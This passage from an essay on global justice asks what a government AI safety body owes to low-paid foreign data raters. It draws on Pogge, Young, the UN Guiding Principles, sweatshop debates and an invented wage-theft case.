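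These results give an American minister little support for saying that voters want the country to act alone, but they also don't show that voters would accept a real sacrifice for foreigners. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) found that people in many countries back cooperation more when it improves life at home and doesn't come at their expense. Opinion may be shifting a little. Hope and Damluji report in *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* that agreement with the statement "I want my taxes to go towards global problems" rose in nearly every country in 2026, in a yearly Ipsos survey of more than 22,000 people in 31 countries. But that statement is about global problems in general, and nobody in these surveys had to choose between a cheaper AI test and better pay for the people who rate the answers.

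People abroad who are harmed by a country's decisions also have no vote there, and they may not trust its government. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a Pew survey in 25 countries, in which a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU. A majority of voters can authorise their government to spend less on foreigners, but they can't consent to harm on foreigners' behalf.

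### Pogge on harm

Thomas Pogge based an argument on this difference in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). He accepted that people may do more for their families and compatriots than for strangers, but argued that special ties can add to what people owe those close to them without reducing what they owe everyone else. For example, a parent may buy shoes only for her own child, but she may not take shoes from the neighbour's child.

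Nagel and Miller could agree with that. More controversially, Pogge claimed that rich countries are already harming the world's poor. He argued that their governments have the most influence over international rules on trade, debt and property, and that these rules foreseeably leave many people without basic rights, although better rules are feasible. In his view, citizens of rich countries who support the rules are therefore taking part in a harm, not merely failing to solve the problem of poverty abroad.

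Critics such as Mathias Risse argue that the global order may have helped the poor on balance, since incomes and life expectancy in most poor countries have risen greatly over two centuries. Pogge replied that the right comparison is with a feasible order that would secure people's human rights, not with the past or with no order at all. His comparison seems right in some cases. For example, an employer who illegally withholds a tenth of a worker's wages harms her even if she earns more than she did in her last job. But the comparison is harder to apply to the world economy, where people disagree about which alternatives are feasible.

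A safety body has much less influence than a finance ministry, but Pogge's argument could still apply to its work on standards. Suppose a government used its influence to get an international committee to adopt a testing standard that only its own companies could afford to meet. Developers in poorer countries would lose business because of that standard, not because nobody had helped them. To justify it, the government would have to show that the standard made AI safer and that a cheaper one would not have done as well.

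### Young on shared responsibility

Pogge's argument still needs somebody who imposes the harm, which is difficult to establish when supply chains are long. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006) gives the example of J.C. Penney, an American retailer that bought clothes through an American importer. The importer dealt with a Filipino exporter, which used a local contractor to organise smaller factories and people sewing at home. Each firm can say that it is under pressure from the one above it, and the retailer can say that it employs none of the workers.

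Young accepted that people who directly do wrong are liable for it, such as a manager who has workers beaten for organising. But Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process also shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have broken no rule. The aim is to prevent future harm by acting together to change the conditions that produce it, since punishing one factory does little if two more open elsewhere. Those with more power, or more to gain from the process, should usually do more.

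On this view, national borders have no special importance. Young thought that political institutions exist largely to make existing relationships fair, so duties of justice can cross borders when those relationships do. *Young’s Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* argues that the model suits outsourcing, subcontracting and app-based work better than older ideas that look for one party to blame. The model also fits AI data work well, because developers buy that work through contractors and platforms.

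People may not act on a responsibility they share with millions of others. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down real guilt, in this case that of American voters who re-elected a president in the middle of an unjust war. Martha Nussbaum similarly argued in her foreword to Young's last book that people who have a responsibility to act and keep failing to do so should at some point be blamed. Young didn't want blame to crowd out cooperation, but she never denied that some people are guilty. Her model is probably best for identifying who should help fix a problem, and much weaker for working out how much each person must do.

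### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The principles are not a treaty. Under them, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies must respect human rights wherever they operate, and both should give victims access to a remedy.

Under Principle 13, a company should avoid causing or contributing to abuses. It should also try to prevent abuses directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it did nothing to bring them about. So a developer can't excuse itself by saying that its contractor employed the raters. If the developer has little influence over the contractor, it should try to get more. It may eventually have to end the relationship, but under Principle 19 it should first consider whether doing so would harm people.

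The principles give less guidance on what a government must do abroad. According to the official commentary, human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate their companies' foreign activities nor forbids them from doing so. Principles 6 and 8 matter more for safety bodies. Under Principle 6, states should promote respect for human rights among the companies they buy from. Under Principle 8, they should ensure that agencies that shape business practices observe the state's human rights obligations while carrying out their mandates. Principle 8 partly answers the mandate argument, because it treats those obligations as conditions on an agency's ordinary work.

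Many campaigners think the principles are too weak because companies can ignore them without breaking any law. John Ruggie, who led the work on them, had seen governments fail to support an earlier, more demanding UN draft. His version passed with no votes against it, and later supply chain laws have borrowed from it. But broad agreement on a non-binding text is weak evidence that behaviour has changed, much as Downs and his co-authors warned about treaties.

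### When a bad job is the best one available

Matt Zwolinski argued in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007) that concern for low-paid workers could hurt them. In his view, others should respect a worker's decision to accept a low-paid job because it is a choice about her own life. Her decision is also evidence that she prefers the job to her alternatives, so a law or boycott that removes it overrides her choice and probably leaves her with something worse. Zwolinski did not defend forced labour or fraud, because in those cases the worker hasn't freely chosen what she gets.

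The argument is strong against people who would simply stop buying from poor countries. For example, Meta's withdrawal from Sama does not seem to have helped the workers in Nairobi who then received redundancy notices.

Critics reply that a deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair. Suppose a data worker could earn $1 an hour elsewhere, and her work is worth $11 an hour to the client after other costs. Any wage between $1 and $11 makes both better off. At $2, she gets $1 of the $10 gain and the client gets $9. She has reason to accept because $2 is more than she could earn elsewhere, so her acceptance doesn't show that the split is fair.

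Michael Kates (2015) pointed out that workers' individual choices may also differ from the rule they would choose together. Imagine 100 people who each earn $2 and could earn $1 elsewhere. Under a minimum wage of $3, 20 of them lose their jobs and earn $1 instead. If everyone is equally likely to lose their job, each worker's expected wage is 0.8 × $3 + 0.2 × $1, or $2.60, which is better than $2. Without a minimum, each would still take a job at $2, since refusing alone would mean earning $1. With these wages, the minimum raises average earnings as long as more than half keep their jobs.

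Zwolinski could answer that the average hides the 20 people who now earn $1, who may have been the poorest to begin with. How many people lose their jobs is a question of fact. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse (2010) studied anti-sweatshop campaigns in Indonesia in the 1990s. They found large wage increases at the targeted factories and no significant fall in employment, although profits fell and smaller plants were more likely to close. These results are encouraging, but they come from one country and from factories, which are harder to move than online data work.

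An experiment in Ethiopia casts some doubt on the idea that people who take such jobs have found their best option. Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon (2018) worked with five firms that chose among applicants by lottery. Most of those who got a job soon left the sector, and the jobs had little effect on their incomes and increased serious health problems. Applicants who instead received $300 and some business training earned about a third more. The workers may have chosen sensibly with what they knew, and then changed their minds. This supports leaving them free to choose, as Zwolinski wants, but also telling them more about the job in advance, which matters for someone about to screen violent videos.

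Young accepted that higher wages might eliminate some jobs under normal market conditions. But she replied that where normal wages are below subsistence, this is a better reason to reject those conditions than to oppose a living wage.

### Labour standards as protectionism

Governments of poorer countries have long suspected rich ones of demanding labour standards to protect their own workers from competition. If the United States required companies to pay every foreign data worker $15 an hour, some of the work would probably return to the United States, and Kenya would lose an industry because of a rule presented as a way to help Kenyans.

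The members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) tried to settle this at their 1996 ministerial meeting in Singapore. In their declaration, they renewed their commitment to core labour standards and named the ILO as the body responsible for them. They also rejected the use of labour standards "for protectionist purposes" and agreed that the comparative advantage of countries, particularly low-wage developing ones, "must in no way be put into question".

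The two halves of that text are compatible, though people who oppose any link between trade and labour tend to quote the second. None of the ILO's core standards sets a wage, so a country can keep the advantage of low wages and still let its data workers form a union. The ILO's members made this distinction clearer in a 2008 declaration, which said that violating basic rights at work can't count as a legitimate comparative advantage.

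Concern for workers can be real and still come with a protectionist motive, so it helps to look at who is making a demand and who would pay for it. Kenyan moderators have formed a union and gone to court themselves, which makes it hard to dismiss their demands as American protectionism. A proposal from CAISI would invite more suspicion, because its mandate is to support American industry. Partners would have more reason to trust the proposal if American buyers paid the extra cost and agreed not to move the work.

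### A safety body and its own raters

Suppose a safety body with a $10 million budget pays a contractor for 5,000 hours of work by raters in a poorer country. The raters check whether an AI judge has correctly scored answers in their language. A tester then learns that they earn $1.20 an hour, below the local legal minimum of $1.50. The contractor has also withheld a month's wages and threatened to dismiss anyone who complains. These numbers are invented.

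On every position above, withholding the wages is wrong. Even Zwolinski's defence of low-paid jobs doesn't cover this case, because the raters haven't received the pay they agreed to work for. Goodin, Miller and Nagel would let the body do more for its own citizens, but cheating a foreigner of her wages harms her rather than just helping her less. The mandate argument doesn't justify delaying payment either, because paying for the work is part of running the test.

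Nearly all of them would also oppose cancelling the contract at once. Zwolinski would object because the raters would lose the job they had chosen. Young would expect the contractor to treat the next client's raters the same way, and under the UN principles, a buyer should consider the harm that leaving would cause. The body should instead continue the work only if the contractor pays the arrears and stops the threats. It should also tell its minister, who can decide whether other departments use the same contractor.

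The case for paying the legal minimum wage is a little more contentious. On Zwolinski's argument, a worker might reasonably prefer a job that pays less than the minimum to no job. But a government office has its own reasons not to profit from breaking another country's law, and raising pay by 30 cents an hour would cost it only $1,500.

These philosophers disagree more about whether the body should pay above the minimum. Nagel's theory requires higher pay only if $1.50 an hour leaves people in serious need, and Miller's only if that rate leaves them below a basic level of rights. Young would ask the body to join other buyers in raising pay for everyone doing such work, while Zwolinski would call a higher wage generous but not required. Paying $3 an hour would cost $9,000 more than the present rate, or perhaps $18,000 more if the contractor's charges doubled the increase. Either amount is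 less than 0.2% of the budget, so the body could pay it without deciding which philosopher is right.

If the underpaid raters had worked for the developer whose model the body is testing, the body would have less power to help them and a weaker duty to do so. It would have no contract with their employer, and a developer that disliked its questions might stop providing models. The UN principles would place the main responsibility on the developer. The body could still ask how the developer's contractors treat raters and pass the answer to the labour ministry, which has the mandate the body lacks. The disagreement about wages would matter much more in this case, because a large developer may buy millions of hours of this work, and an extra $1.80 an hour would cost it millions of dollars.
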